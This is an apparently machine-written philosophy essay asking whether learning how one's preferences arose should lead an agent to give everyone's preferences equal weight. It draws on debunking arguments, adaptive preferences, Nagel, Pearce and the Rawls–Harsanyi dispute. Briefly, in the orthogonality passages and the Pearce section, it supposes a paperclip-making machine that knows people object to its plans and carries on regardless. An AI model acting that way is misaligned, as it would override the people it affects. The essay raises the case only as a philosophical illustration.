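# Whether reflection on how one's preferences arose leads to egalitarian values

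## What is being claimed, and in what sense are preferences arbitrary?

The claim is that reflecting on how its preferences arose can lead an agent to egalitarian values. An agent here is anything that acts on what it wants, such as a person, an animal or perhaps a machine. The agent learns where its preferences came from, whether genes, upbringing, training or chance, and sees that the same process could easily have given it different ones. This discovery is supposed to push it towards giving everyone's preferences the same weight as its own.

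A preference here is a ranking of outcomes that guides an agent's choices. Someone who chooses tea over coffee has one, and so does someone who would save their own child before two strangers. A belief, such as the belief that the kettle is on, is either true or false, but it is not obvious that a preference for tea is either. Someone who learns that a belief came from a bad source generally knows to check it. It is much less clear what to do about a preference that came from a bad source, or from no source in particular.

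Philosophers have long argued over parts of this idea, under headings such as luck and impartiality. A compact version of the whole idea appears in a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The thread follows a June 2008 essay on how many different kinds of mind there could be, whose author warned readers against generalising about all of them. Will Newsome later objected that the author had overlooked the ways in which minds might grow alike as they grew more intelligent. He said he had been working for a year at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He wrote that egalitarianism, altruism and curiosity were "to some extent convergent".

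Another reader asked Newsome why minds without a shared heritage should converge. He answered that self-knowledge seemed likely to promote egalitarianism, specifically knowledge of the process that made you and of "the arbitrarity in how you ended up with your preferences". He gave an aesthetic reason, which he did not explain, and a reason from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. His game-theoretic reason was that members of an intelligent species will either evolve together or learn to copy one another, even as rivals, and that social animals that interact repeatedly will probably come to cooperate and may become altruists.

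He said all this in a few sentences, which he called scattershot and sleep-deprived. He said he would write up his "mountain of intuitions" if he ever turned them into respectable arguments. The comment is therefore a hunch, and it would be unfair to judge it as a finished theory. But many people seem to share the hunch in some form, so it is worth spelling out.

### The argument in four steps

Newsome did not say how one gets from the history of a preference to equality. A natural way to fill the gap is this:

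1. My preferences have a cause.
2. The process that caused them could easily have given me others.
3. Nothing favours my preferences over those others, or over the ones that other people have.
4. So I should give everyone's preferences equal weight.

Suppose an agent's choices affect only itself and one stranger. It weighs its own welfare at 0.9 and the stranger's at 0.1, and it scores each option by multiplying each gain by its weight and adding the results. Ten units of welfare for itself score 9 and fifty units for the stranger score 5, so it chooses the ten units for itself. In general, it will give up a unit of its own welfare only if the stranger gains more than nine units.

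Then it learns that a coin toss set these weights, and that tails would have given it 0.1 for itself and 0.9 for the stranger. If it switched to equal weights of 0.5 each, its ten units would score 5 and the stranger's fifty would score 25, so it would choose the fifty for the stranger instead. Which option it should choose therefore depends on whether learning about the coin toss should change its weights.

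Steps 1 and 2 hold in the example by stipulation, but they may not hold for real agents. It is easy to grant that preferences have some cause, but step 2 depends on what that cause was and how easily it could have produced different preferences, which are questions for biology and psychology. Some traits vary freely as species evolve, while others barely change. ATP synthase, the molecular machine that produces the cell's fuel, has hardly changed in two billion years, because so many other genes rely on it that a mutation tends to break something. Perhaps an aversion to injury is similarly constrained and a fondness for sad songs is not. A defender of step 2 has to specify which preferences they mean and how different the process could have made them. They also have to say whether the creature with the other preferences would still have been *me*, which is easier to believe if the difference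 came from going to another school than if it came from having different genes.

Step 3 is a different kind of claim because it is about reasons, and biology alone cannot establish it. The agent with the coin knows exactly how it came to have 0.9, but this doesn't show that there is no reason to have 0.9. Each of us may have some special responsibility for our own life, and the coin toss is no evidence for or against that. Someone could defend step 3 by rebutting each candidate reason, or by arguing for a general principle that a preference with that sort of history loses whatever support it seemed to have.

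Step 4 also needs a principle about what to do when no reason favours any particular weights, and that principle needs its own defence. Even if nothing favours 0.9, it doesn't follow that the agent should count itself and the stranger equally, at 0.5 each. Suppose tails would have given the agent 0.8 for itself and 0.2 for the stranger. Its actual weights would be just as much a matter of luck, but neither side of the coin would have given it equal weights. The agent could also keep the weights it has, since nothing favours the alternatives either.

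### What "arbitrary" can mean

Much of the argument's pull comes from a single word, and people use that word for at least three different things.

People who call a preference arbitrary sometimes mean that it is contingent, or could easily have been otherwise. A man who supports his hometown football club would support a different one if his parents had moved when he was two. Sometimes they mean that no reason favours the preference over the alternatives, as when a shopper faces two identical tins of soup and takes the left one. And sometimes they mean that it is undeserved, in that the person did nothing to earn it, as with a cheerful temperament or a large inheritance.

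A preference can be arbitrary in one of these senses and not in another, though the senses are easy to confuse because they often occur together. A student who guesses the right answer to a multiple-choice question could easily have ticked another box, but there is still an excellent reason to prefer the box she ticked. A woman who is kind because her parents were kind might well have turned out differently, and she did nothing to earn her parents, but it doesn't follow that there is no reason to value kindness. Conversely, a sweet tooth may be close to inevitable in an animal whose ancestors lived on fruit, but inevitability is not a reason in its favour. A taste for difficult music may take years of practice, so that its owner has in some sense earned it, even though acquiring it depended on having one good teacher.

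It is clearest to call a preference "contingent" if it could easily have been otherwise and "arbitrary" if no reason favours it over the alternatives. A preference can then be contingent without being arbitrary. Newsome's phrase is mostly about contingency, since he was writing about how one *ended up* with certain preferences. That establishes step 2, but step 3 is about the absence of reasons. A reader who confuses the two senses of "arbitrary" will think step 2 has already proved step 3, when it only describes the history of a preference.

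Desert isn't part of the four steps, but it may explain some of the feeling behind them, because the familiar thought that nobody earned their starting point in life is close to the thought that nobody earned their tastes. Desert may not support the same conclusion, though, since "I did not deserve this" sounds more like a complaint about who has what than about whose preferences should count.

### Equal weight, equal shares and tolerance

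"Egalitarian" is as unclear as "arbitrary". Step 4 concludes with equal weight, the rule that each individual's preferences or interests count the same in a decision. A person could follow that rule and still accept unequal results. Suppose one policy gives Ann ten units of welfare and Ben two, while another gives them five each. If we weigh the two people equally and add up their welfare, the first policy comes out ahead, with a total of twelve to the second's ten.

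Distributive egalitarianism is a different view, on which it matters in itself how evenly people share goods or welfare. Someone who holds it will see an objection to the first policy that the sum leaves out. The two views are easy to confuse. In the discussion beneath an online copy of Peter Singer's *All Animals Are Equal*, one reader complained that Singer used the language of equality very differently from most contemporary egalitarians, and that people keep conflating the two conceptions. Another replied that Singer had committed himself to neither, and was making a point that every plausible egalitarian accepts, that equal consideration of interests does not require equal treatment. A pig has no use for a vote, so one can fully consider its interests without giving it one.

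Equal shares are also controversial. In *Egalitarianism Is False*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) grants that many philosophers value something of this kind but argues that they are very likely mistaken. An argument from the origins of preferences might establish equal weight without resolving this dispute.

The weakest conclusion is tolerance. After learning about the coin, our agent might think that it cares mostly about itself, that the stranger cares mostly about the stranger, and that neither is making a mistake, and decide not to stand in the stranger's way. It keeps its 0.9 and only stops regarding the stranger's weights as an error to correct. Many people who say that reflecting on their upbringing made them more open-minded may mean only this. Tolerance also has a limit, since an agent that welcomed every possible set of values equally would seem to have no priorities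 left.

"Equal weight" is also ambiguous, because counting *preferences* equally and counting *welfare* equally can give different answers. An agent might want the world full of paperclips and work tirelessly towards that, yet be no better off if it succeeds, perhaps because it has no conscious experience. Its preference would count under the first rule but might not under the second. The four steps begin with preferences, so they lead more naturally to the first rule, but people who find the argument attractive often seem to have creatures with welfare in mind.

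### What reflection would do and what it should do

Newsome predicted that knowledge of one's origins would *promote* egalitarianism, which is a claim about what happens to minds. The four-step argument concludes what an agent *should* do. Either could be right without the other. Agents might become more egalitarian after long reflection for reasons that don't justify the change, such as fatigue or a wish to be liked. Or the argument might be sound without changing how anyone acts. The agent with the coin could follow each step, agree that it ought to use a weight of 0.5, and keep using 0.9.

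Psychologists can test the prediction, at least on people, by having them think about luck and origins and then observing how they divide things, but the claim about what agents ought to do needs argument. Results about people also may not apply to other minds. When Newsome cited the growing humaneness of human values, one critic in the thread objected that an AI need not be a person, so trends among humans may be weak evidence about it.

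Both claims also depend on what counts as reflection. The usual philosophical account is reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's particular judgements and general principles fit together after the person has revised each, where needed, in light of the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, working towards that state is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Reflective equilibrium has a narrow and a wide version.

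In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person starts with the moral judgements they are confident about and looks for a small set of principles that fits them. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares this to a linguist writing down rules that capture how somebody already speaks. Our agent can do this easily. It judges that curing its own headache, worth one unit, matters more than mending the stranger's ankle, worth eight. The principle "my welfare counts nine times as much as a stranger's" fits that judgement, since nine times one is more than eight. The agent can therefore bring its principles and judgements into agreement without considering the coin.

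In the wide version, as the political philosopher John Rawls wrote in 1971, one should also consider every set of principles with which one could plausibly bring one's judgements into line, along with the philosophical case for each. The agent now has to treat equal weighting as a serious rival and hear the best arguments for it, one of which involves the coin. So the idea that learning about one's origins leads to equality is about *wide* reflection. The definition doesn't guarantee that an agent will ever reach a wide equilibrium, or that there is only one to reach.

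The same critic in the thread used a less demanding standard. For him, an agent is reflectively consistent if it has no impulse to change its goals, and any agent can achieve this, whatever its goals, by removing such impulses. By that standard, the agent could keep its 0.9 forever by deleting its doubts about the coin. Wide reflective equilibrium doesn't allow this, because it requires the agent to answer its doubts.

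The view opposed to this prediction is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The weak form is only about what is possible. An agent can work out how to make paperclips, so some possible mind is devoted to making them. In the strong form, that mind need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in how it reflects on itself.

The essay above the thread makes a related point with arithmetic. Among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, any claim about what all minds do has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a single exception is enough. This is compatible with Newsome's view, as is the weak form of the thesis, because he held only that egalitarianism was convergent "to some extent". The strong form is harder to reconcile with his view. If it is true, an agent can know everything about where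 its love of paperclips came from, reflect on it without error, and still go back to making paperclips.

That would refute the prediction as a claim about all agents who reflect well, though a weaker claim about most of them, or about creatures with a history like ours, could still be true. It would not refute the four steps, because someone who accepts even the strong form can still hold that the paperclip maker ought to count others equally but never will.

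## Is learning what caused a preference a reason to give it up?

The agent with the coin learned that chance had set its weights. Whether this gives it a reason to change them depends on whether an attitude's cause can ever count against the attitude. Philosophers have mostly studied this question for beliefs, which are the easier case because a belief can at least be false.

The grounds for a belief are the reasons that might justify it, and they can also be among its causes. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with White's belief that Tom's new baby is a boy. If asked why, he could say he remembers that the baby is named Owen, which is usually a boy's name. That memory is part of what causes his belief, and it is also his ground for it. Many causes, though, aren't grounds. Someone who hears "you only think that because your parents were liberals" may agree that it's true,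 but would never have offered it as a reason.

### When a cause undermines a belief

The best-known example is in the political philosopher G. A. Cohen's book *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). As a young man, Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting. Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") from those that are true because of how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, since going to Oxford is no evidence that the distinction is sound.

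The simplest principle that would explain his unease is that learning you would have believed the opposite if some irrelevant factor had been different always weakens support for your belief. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, shows that this is too strong. Albert loves spaghetti, eats too much one night, can't sleep, and goes for a walk at one in the morning. He finds the corner shop open, though he had thought it closed at midnight. If he liked spaghetti less, he would still believe that the shop closed at midnight, but he has no reason to doubt what he saw. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* contains a similar example: if a tribe of flat-earthers had raised you, you would think the earth is flat, but this does nothing to undermine your belief that it is round.

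Cohen could reply that Albert's walk gave him new evidence, whereas the students at Oxford and Harvard had the same arguments. That reply doesn't address Mogensen's other case, in which a man studies probability to impress a woman he loves and develops very good intuitions about chances. He now answers a problem differently than he would have without her, but he still has no reason to distrust his answer. The simple principle would also rule out a large share of anyone's beliefs about religion or politics. Cohen saw this difficulty and in the end suggested setting the puzzle aside.

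According to White, Cohen's reason for doubt comes mostly from the fact that many able philosophers disagree with him, and little from what caused his belief. White thinks their disagreement would give Cohen just as much reason for doubt if the two opinions were scattered at random across both universities. Roughly, the cause of a belief counts against it only to the extent that it draws attention to some other reason for doubt, usually disagreement.

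This view has trouble with the case where Harvard has no graduate students. White considers that case and grants that Cohen should still worry if he has good reason to think that any students Harvard did admit would reject the distinction. White says this is still a worry about disagreement. But the students who would disagree don't exist, and White also holds that a merely hypothetical opponent is no threat, since someone could always disagree with anything.

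Mogensen tries to repair the view with an example about a restaurant bill. You work out that each person owes $43, but your seventeen companions, all experts at mental arithmetic, get $45. You should doubt your answer. Suppose instead that you foresee their answer and use a ray gun to make them agree with you before any of them has thought of $45. Nobody disagrees with you, but you have no more right to be confident than if they had. So disagreement that is missing only for an arbitrary reason matters as much as actual disagreement, and Cohen can worry about the missing disagreement of students whom Harvard never admitted.

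In *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, Mogensen (2016) discusses "contingency anxiety", the unease people feel on finding that a belief of theirs depends on an arbitrary feature of their background. He argues that if this discovery ever gives them a reason to revise the belief, it does so because of the disagreement involved, a view he calls the Disagreement Hypothesis. The cause of a belief still matters on this view, because it affects which opponents one can dismiss. If a father praises his daughter's mediocre violin playing, another listener can discount his opinion as biased. But when two groups of philosophers disagree and the only other difference between them is where they studied, neither can dismiss the other in this way. Mogensen therefore thinks, unlike White, that Cohen has more to worry about when philosophers' opinions vary with where they studied than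 when they vary at random.

Mogensen's principle doesn't cover every case in which a cause seems to undermine a belief. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* describes a virus that makes its hosts believe that sunlight is extremely dangerous. This fits the usual pattern of a debunking argument, in which some process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, so someone who learns about the process should abandon the belief. Suppose that everybody has the virus and that without it they would have had no opinion about sunlight. Then nobody disagrees or would have disagreed, but learning about the virus still looks like an excellent reason for doubt. Mogensen can fairly answer that he was only explaining contingency anxiety, and he does say that a belief's history can discredit it in other ways. But a more general principle then has to come from somewhere else.

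The main example in *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) is a case where learning what caused a belief gives you reason to doubt it. You take part in an experiment, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters later tell you that the video they showed you beforehand contained hidden cues for half the subjects, priming them to read the data that way. They won't tell you which half you were in. It would be absurd to reply that pet therapy does work, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been in the half that saw no cues.

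Suppose unprimed readers reach the right conclusion 90% of the time and primed readers only 50%. Before the letter, you could reasonably have been about 90% confident in your conclusion. After it, given an even chance that you were primed, your confidence would fall to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%, or 70%.

Vavova's principle is that you must revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief itself or on the arguments that led you to it. The experimental subject has such a reason, but Albert doesn't. Whether Cohen has one depends on the details. He regarded the two universities as equally good, so if there is a fact of the matter about the distinction, one group must be mistaken, and it could easily be his. He could stop worrying if he knew that Harvard's teachers were far more charismatic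 than Oxford's and that their students tended to adopt their views for that reason.

She rejects the stricter principle that you must revise unless you have independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken. Nobody could meet that standard for everything at once, so it leads to doubting everything.

Vavova raises a case that her own principle doesn't settle, in which all of Cohen's other beliefs rest on his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction, like an upside-down pyramid on its point. To assess that belief independently, he would have to set aside everything he thinks, which would leave him nothing to assess it with. Vavova concludes that he needn't revise it, because evidence only counts as evidence against a background of things one takes for granted. That seems right as far as it goes, but it has an odd result. If a hypnotist plants a belief that little else depends on, the person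 has to give it up when they find out, but they can keep it if everything else they believe has come to rest on it. This matters for preferences because an agent's most basic preferences may be at the bottom of a similar pyramid.

### Whether a preference can be mistaken

These arguments assume that a person's views can be mistaken. Mogensen says at the outset that he is treating moral commitments as beliefs, which evidence can support or undermine. Vavova thinks Cohen should worry only if we suppose there is a fact about the analytic/synthetic distinction that he could get wrong.

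A man might prefer vanilla ice cream to chocolate because his grandmother served it every Sunday. If she had served chocolate, he would like chocolate. Learning this gives him no reason to think he is mistaken, because he never thought vanilla was correct. A friend who prefers chocolate isn't contradicting him either, so they don't have the kind of disagreement that worries Mogensen. His grandmother's habits explain why he likes vanilla and why it gives him pleasure, but they aren't a reason against either.

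Preferences that rest on false information are different. A woman might prefer a twelve-hour drive to a one-hour flight because she read that flying is more dangerous. When she learns that the figures she read were wrong, she has a clear reason to reconsider, and Vavova's principle explains why. The principle applies to her belief about safety, though, and she loses her preference for driving because it depended on that belief.

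Whether a preference still depends on its original cause matters more than how it arose. Suppose a woman took up cycling because she read in a magazine, wrongly, that it would cure her asthma, and ten years later she loves the early mornings and the hills. Her preference began with the magazine's mistake, but she no longer needs that mistake as a reason to cycle, so learning about it should hardly affect her.

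The hardest cases are preferences that people form because they can't get what they would otherwise want. The political theorist Jon Elster called these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. For example, a girl whose village sends only boys to school may come to feel that she never wanted an education, and may say so sincerely.

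The girl's preference against schooling seems flawed in a way that a taste for vanilla doesn't. One explanation is modelled on the debunking argument about beliefs. The fox would have despised any grapes it couldn't reach, however sweet, so its contempt isn't evidence that the grapes were bad. Likewise, the girl would have turned against schooling whether or not it would have been good for her. But this explanation works only if there is some fact about what would be good for her that her preference ought to reflect. Someone who thinks she would flourish at school can therefore use it, but someone who thinks her good simply is whatever she prefers can't.

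Even with these preferences, the cause alone doesn't settle whether to give them up. Elster distinguished unconscious adaptation from deliberate attempts to change one's own desires. A climber who loses the use of her legs might set out to become absorbed in chess, and succeed. Her new passion exists only because she can no longer climb, just as the fox's contempt exists only because it can't reach the grapes. Yet few people would call her passion a defect. She can admit that climbing was wonderful, whereas the fox has to deceive itself about the grapes. Elster also suggested looking at what happens when the option becomes available. If someone offers the girl a place at school and her indifference quickly disappears, that is good evidence that the lack of a place was sustaining it.

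Adaptive preferences also complicate the egalitarian argument. A rule that gives equal weight to everyone's existing preferences will not discount the girl's indifference to school. How a preference arose may therefore be a reason to give it less weight, or to ask what the person would want in better circumstances.

### Brandt's test

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) centers on what people would want if they knew the facts. Brandt, an American moral philosopher, proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive, or result from, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at times when those facts can affect the desire. The facts can include how the desire arose. Only the information may change the desire, so nobody may use moral language, reward or the prestige of an expert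 to talk the person out of it.

Suppose Daniel wants to be a surgeon. When he was six, his father used to tell visitors proudly that he would be a surgeon one day, and the idea came to feel good. Daniel now collects the facts. His father has since died and would have been just as proud of a judge. His brother, whom their father praised for his drawings, wants to be an architect. Surgeons spend many nights on call. Some of their patients can use their hands again, and some die. Daniel often pictures all this in detail, including when he is filling in his application forms and the wish is strongest.

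Brandt relied on the psychology of conditioning, in which a desire that grew out of repeated association with something pleasant can fade when the association stops. So Daniel's wish may weaken as he repeatedly pictures the operating theatre without his proud father there. Suppose that after two months he no longer cares about being called a surgeon but still wants to repair injured hands. By Brandt's test, his desire for the title was irrational and his desire to do the work is rational, even though his father's praise produced both. On this view, a desire with a discreditable or accidental origin is still rational if it persists when the person fully understands that origin.

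Brandt's test of whether a desire survives reflection on the relevant facts is clearly better than asking only where the desire came from, and it doesn't require desires to be true or false. But a desire may persist or disappear for reasons unrelated to its merit. A dinner guest who keeps vividly picturing everyone's digestion may lose the wish to eat with friends, yet it would be strange to conclude that the wish was irrational. Brandt can't easily dismiss digestion as irrelevant, because he counted a fact as relevant if thinking about it would affect the desire. Conversely, a man whose parents beat a hatred of some minority into him at the age of four may go over the facts for years and still hate that minority. His hatred passes the test because it is deeply ingrained, which is not a reason to keep it.

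If the agent with the coin went through cognitive psychotherapy, it would repeatedly picture the toss, the stranger's life and its own life. Its weight for itself might fall from 0.9 to 0.5, stay at 0.9, or fall to 0.1 because the agent had become sick of thinking about itself. Any of these outcomes would count as rational under Brandt's test. The test can therefore identify which of the agent's desires are stable under information, but showing that the stable ones will be egalitarian requires evidence about how the agent's mind works.

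### Judging preferences by other preferences

This is still a problem if the agent judges its desires instead of just waiting to see which ones survive, because whatever it judges them by will also have a cause.

Suppose the agent also strongly wants luck not to determine how it treats others. It objects to its weight of 0.9 because a coin toss set it. Then it learns that a second coin toss produced this aversion to luck, and that tails would have left it indifferent. If originating in a coin toss is enough to discredit a preference, the aversion to luck is discredited too, and the agent loses its reason for objecting to the 0.9. If it isn't enough, the first toss didn't discredit the 0.9 either. The agent could appeal to a third preference to settle the matter, but that preference would also have a cause. The same argument applies to a person whose standards came from parents, teachers and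 evolution.

The regress also applies to egalitarian values. Cohen, an egalitarian about wealth, applied it to himself. Mogensen reports that Cohen imagined an identical twin who was raised in a politically moderate home instead of a communist one and didn't mind limited inequality. Cohen said that meeting such a twin would shake his confidence in his own egalitarianism, and that an imaginary twin should trouble him just as much. If the contingency of a value were a reason to drop it, many committed egalitarians would have to become less egalitarian when they thought about their childhoods.

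The usual reply to the regress is that a person can revise their values only by relying on values they already have. A drug or a blow to the head could change someone's preferences, but it would be just another cause and would give them no reason to change. To have a reason, they must find that one thing they care about conflicts with another, or with the facts. Vavova's point about evidence seems to apply here too: a person can question any one preference by relying on others, but if they set all of them aside at once, they have no basis for questioning any. Wide reflective equilibrium has the same limit.

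Ordinary self-criticism is still possible on this reply. Daniel can use his concern for injured hands to judge his wish for a title, even though both began with his father. Similarly, the agent may use its wish to avoid luck to condemn its 0.9, provided that it still endorses the wish after learning about the second coin. But its reason for condemning the 0.9 is then that wish, and learning about the first coin only prompts the criticism.

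That weakens the egalitarian argument considerably. The cases of vanilla, cycling and chess all count against the general principle that contingent preferences lose their support, so a defender can't easily use it to get from contingency (step 2) to the absence of reasons (step 3). The regress also suggests that anyone who accepted the principle would have no values left from which to conclude anything.

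The discovery can still give some agents a reason to change their preferences. Suppose the agent gave itself 0.9 because it believed that a wise designer had measured everyone's importance and assigned the weights accordingly. When it learns about the coin, it finds out that this belief is false, and the weight loses its support, as the woman's preference for driving did. Or suppose the agent already believes that nobody should get special treatment without a reason that others could accept. It may never have applied this principle to itself until learning about the coin made the question hard to avoid. Many people probably hold a similar principle, so reflecting on luck could change their values considerably. This doesn't settle what weight should replace the 0.9.

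But the agent may have favoured itself only because "this is my life". The coin toss was never part of that reason, so learning about it doesn't make the reason any better or worse. Thinking about its origins might even make an agent more partial. A woman who learns that her family settled in her village only because their cart broke down there may love the place more for it. She loves the village because she comes from there, not because she thought it was better than others, and now she knows how her family came to live there.

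## If no one's preferences are privileged, must all count equally?

Suppose a defender of the four steps overcomes these problems and establishes step 3, that nothing favours my preferences over yours. Step 4 is that I should therefore give everyone's preferences equal weight. But step 3 could be true because nothing supports either your preferences or mine, or because I have good reason to pursue my aims and you have equally good reason to pursue yours. Neither possibility commits me to counting your preferences as much as my own.

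### Looking at one's own life from outside

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), tried to get from the idea that no one's preferences are privileged to something like the idea that everyone's count equally. We understand the world more objectively when we step back from how it looks to us and form a new picture that includes us. Nagel thought we could do the same with values by stepping back from our own lives, looking at everyone's aims, including our own, and asking what reasons anyone has.

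Nagel called a reason agent-neutral if one can state it without referring to the person who has it. "This would reduce the misery in the world" is a reason for anybody. A reason is agent-relative if stating it requires referring to that person, as in "this would be in her own interest". If a court ruling would help Jones and hurt Smith, Jones has an agent-relative reason to hope for it, and Smith has one to hope against it.

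Agent-relative reasons can be even-handed. A rule that everyone should weigh their own welfare at 0.9 and a stranger's at 0.1 doesn't single anyone out, since the stranger may follow it too. So someone can see nothing special about themselves from an impartial viewpoint and still conclude that people should mostly look after their own interests.

Nagel answered with an example in which you and a stranger are in neighbouring hospital beds with severe burns. You see why each of you has a reason to take a painkiller for your own pain, but you ask how the stranger's pain could give you a reason to want him to have one. Nagel thought this question was crazy because the answer is so obvious. The stranger's pain is awful, just as yours is. Seen from outside, the bad thing is the pain itself, and the natural response is "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it."

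Nagel admitted he couldn't prove this, because he found it self-evident and knew of nothing more certain to prove it with. He thought someone who denied it would be unreasonable but wouldn't be contradicting themselves. His view depends heavily on his moral realism, the belief that there are truths about what people have reason to do, whatever they want. He thought stepping back was a way to find these truths. If there are none, a patient who cares only about his own painkiller may be callous, but he hasn't missed any fact.

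Even if Nagel is right about pain, his argument doesn't establish step 4, because he didn't think it extended to preferences in general. Suppose a woman badly wants to become a first-rate pianist. She has a reason to practise, and it may be as strong as her reason to get rid of a headache. Other people have a reason to want her headache to stop, but very little reason to care whether she practises. Nagel thought that pleasure, health, liberty and opportunity matter from an impersonal standpoint, but he denied that satisfying a preference matters from that standpoint just because someone has it.

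Nagel's explanation almost reverses Newsome's hunch. The ambition to play the piano depends on one person's history and circumstances, and for Nagel this is partly why nobody else has to share it. Pain is different because people who feel it want it to stop without having been taught to. So on his view, a preference that depends on someone's particular history may have less of a claim on others, though its owner can still pursue it. If the agent with the coin has one dose of painkiller and the stranger is in much worse pain, the agent should give the dose away, but it can still spend a free afternoon practising the piano.

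Christine Korsgaard, replying to Nagel, argued that values are intersubjective, rather than subjective or objective, and depend on the structure of personal relations. That might still give you a reason to help the man in the next bed. But people have much closer relations with some than with others, so it isn't obvious why her view would lead them to give everyone equal weight.

### Preferences one can feel and preferences one can't

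David Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering, gave another argument for equal weight in the LessWrong comments on the *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), an introduction to the theory of rational choice. He claimed that an ideally rational agent would weigh all preferences by their strength, no matter whose they were. In his example, a woman named Jane vividly feels her desire for a burger but only dimly grasps the cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat cut. Pearce thought this difference in vividness reflects no deep fact about the world, only that Jane happens to have direct access to her own preferences and not to the cow's. He argued that evolution gave each of us the impression of being at the centre of the universe, which helped our ancestors to reproduce but is no guide to what matters.

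When a critic pressed him, Pearce moved the example to a slaveholding society. Jane and another woman, Jill, both own slaves, want a comfortable life, and don't believe in objective moral truths. Both know that their slaves want freedom more strongly than they themselves want comfort. Jill frees her slaves. Jane admits that her slaves' preference is stronger, but she acts on her own because it is the one she can feel. Pearce compared Jane's choice to raiding one's own pension. Jill can't feel what she will want at seventy either, but it would be foolish to ignore it for that reason.

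His point is a good objection to a common kind of partiality. Say Jane's comfort has a strength of 4 and the slaves' wish for freedom a strength of 9. Many real slaveholders told themselves that their slaves were content, which amounts to rating the 9 as a 1 or 2. That is a factual mistake that suited them, and someone who corrects it may find that they can't go on as before.

But Pearce's Jane hasn't made that mistake. She knows the number is 9 and still gives it less weight, and it is hard to see what fact she has got wrong. One reader replied that egoists accept that other people have minds but care more about themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, said that a machine built to make paperclips could know exactly how strongly people objected to its plans and carry on, because their objections have nothing to do with paperclips.

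Pearce replied that fully representing another person's terror includes representing how it feels, and that nobody could do this and remain unmoved. In his view, a bully who enjoys watching his victim squirm has misunderstood what the victim is going through, since nothing about it is enjoyable for the victim. This may be true of some feelings, but another reader pointed out that it might be possible to represent a mental state fully without undergoing it. And even if Jane did feel her slaves' longing for freedom as they feel it, she would then have two strong, conflicting desires. Pearce still needs a reason why she should choose between them by strength alone.

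The comparison with pensions has a similar gap. Saving for old age looks rational to most people because they already care about their whole lives. A man who cared only about the present would find the case for saving no more persuasive than Jane finds the case for freeing her slaves. Pearce could call this man irrational too, but only by assuming the disputed claim that it is irrational to discount a preference because one doesn't feel it now.

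### Choosing without knowing who one is

Political philosophers have approached the question through luck in people's starting positions. Rawls (1999) observed in *A Theory of Justice* that nobody deserves their natural talents or the social position they were born into, a distribution often called the natural lottery. He thought that the basic rules of a society should not favour the lottery's winners, and he proposed a thought experiment to find rules that don't.

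The people in Rawls's original position choose the rules from behind a veil of ignorance. They don't know their class, intelligence or strength. They don't even know their own values or psychological tendencies, so the veil hides their preferences too. Each wants to do well and takes no interest in how the others do. Because nobody can tell which rules would suit them, Rawls thought that whatever they agreed on would be fair.

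He argued that they would insist on equal basic liberties, and would accept inequalities in wealth and power only if these benefited everyone, especially the worst off. The second part resembles maximin, a decision rule that ranks each option by its worst possible result. Someone who follows it judges a society as if they were certain to end up at the bottom.

The economist John Harsanyi had used much the same device before Rawls did, and he drew a different conclusion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, described an observer who ranks societies on the assumption that they have an equal chance of being anyone in them. With *n* people, the chance of being each one is 1/*n*. A rational person facing a gamble multiplies the utility of each result by its probability and adds up the products. (Utility here is a number for how much a result matters to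 the person concerned.) For the observer this gives

(1/*n*)*u*₁ + (1/*n*)*u*₂ + … + (1/*n*)*u*ₙ = (1/*n*)(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ),

which is the average utility of everyone in the society. The observer therefore prefers whichever society has the higher average.

Take a society of two people and a choice between two policies:

| Welfare of the two people | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 10 |
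| 4 and 20 | 12 | 4 |

Harsanyi's observer chooses the second policy because its average welfare is higher, at 12 rather than 10. Someone who follows maximin chooses the first, since the worst off get 10 under it and only 4 under the second, and would still do so if the 20 were raised to 2,000. (Rawls measured people's shares in goods such as rights and income, so putting his view in terms of welfare simplifies it.) The two disagree even though both have set aside everything they know about their own luck.

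Harsanyi thought maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best, was plainly irrational. In one of his examples, you have a dull, badly paid job offer in New York and an excellent one in Chicago, but you would have to fly to Chicago to take it. The plane might crash and kill you, so under maximin you should stay in New York, however safe flying is. He also imagined a doctor with only enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other with terminal cancer, who would live only a few months longer. Harsanyi argued that on Rawls's principle the drug should go to the cancer patient, who is worse off, though it would do the other patient far more good.

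Rawls objected to the equal chances because he thought the people behind the veil shouldn't rely on probabilities with no evidence behind them. Harsanyi replied that they can't avoid using such probabilities. If someone can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins and getting $100 if she loses, their choice shows whether they think her chances are at least even or at most even. By the same reasoning, a person who uses maximin acts as though the worst result were nearly certain, and there is no evidence for that either.

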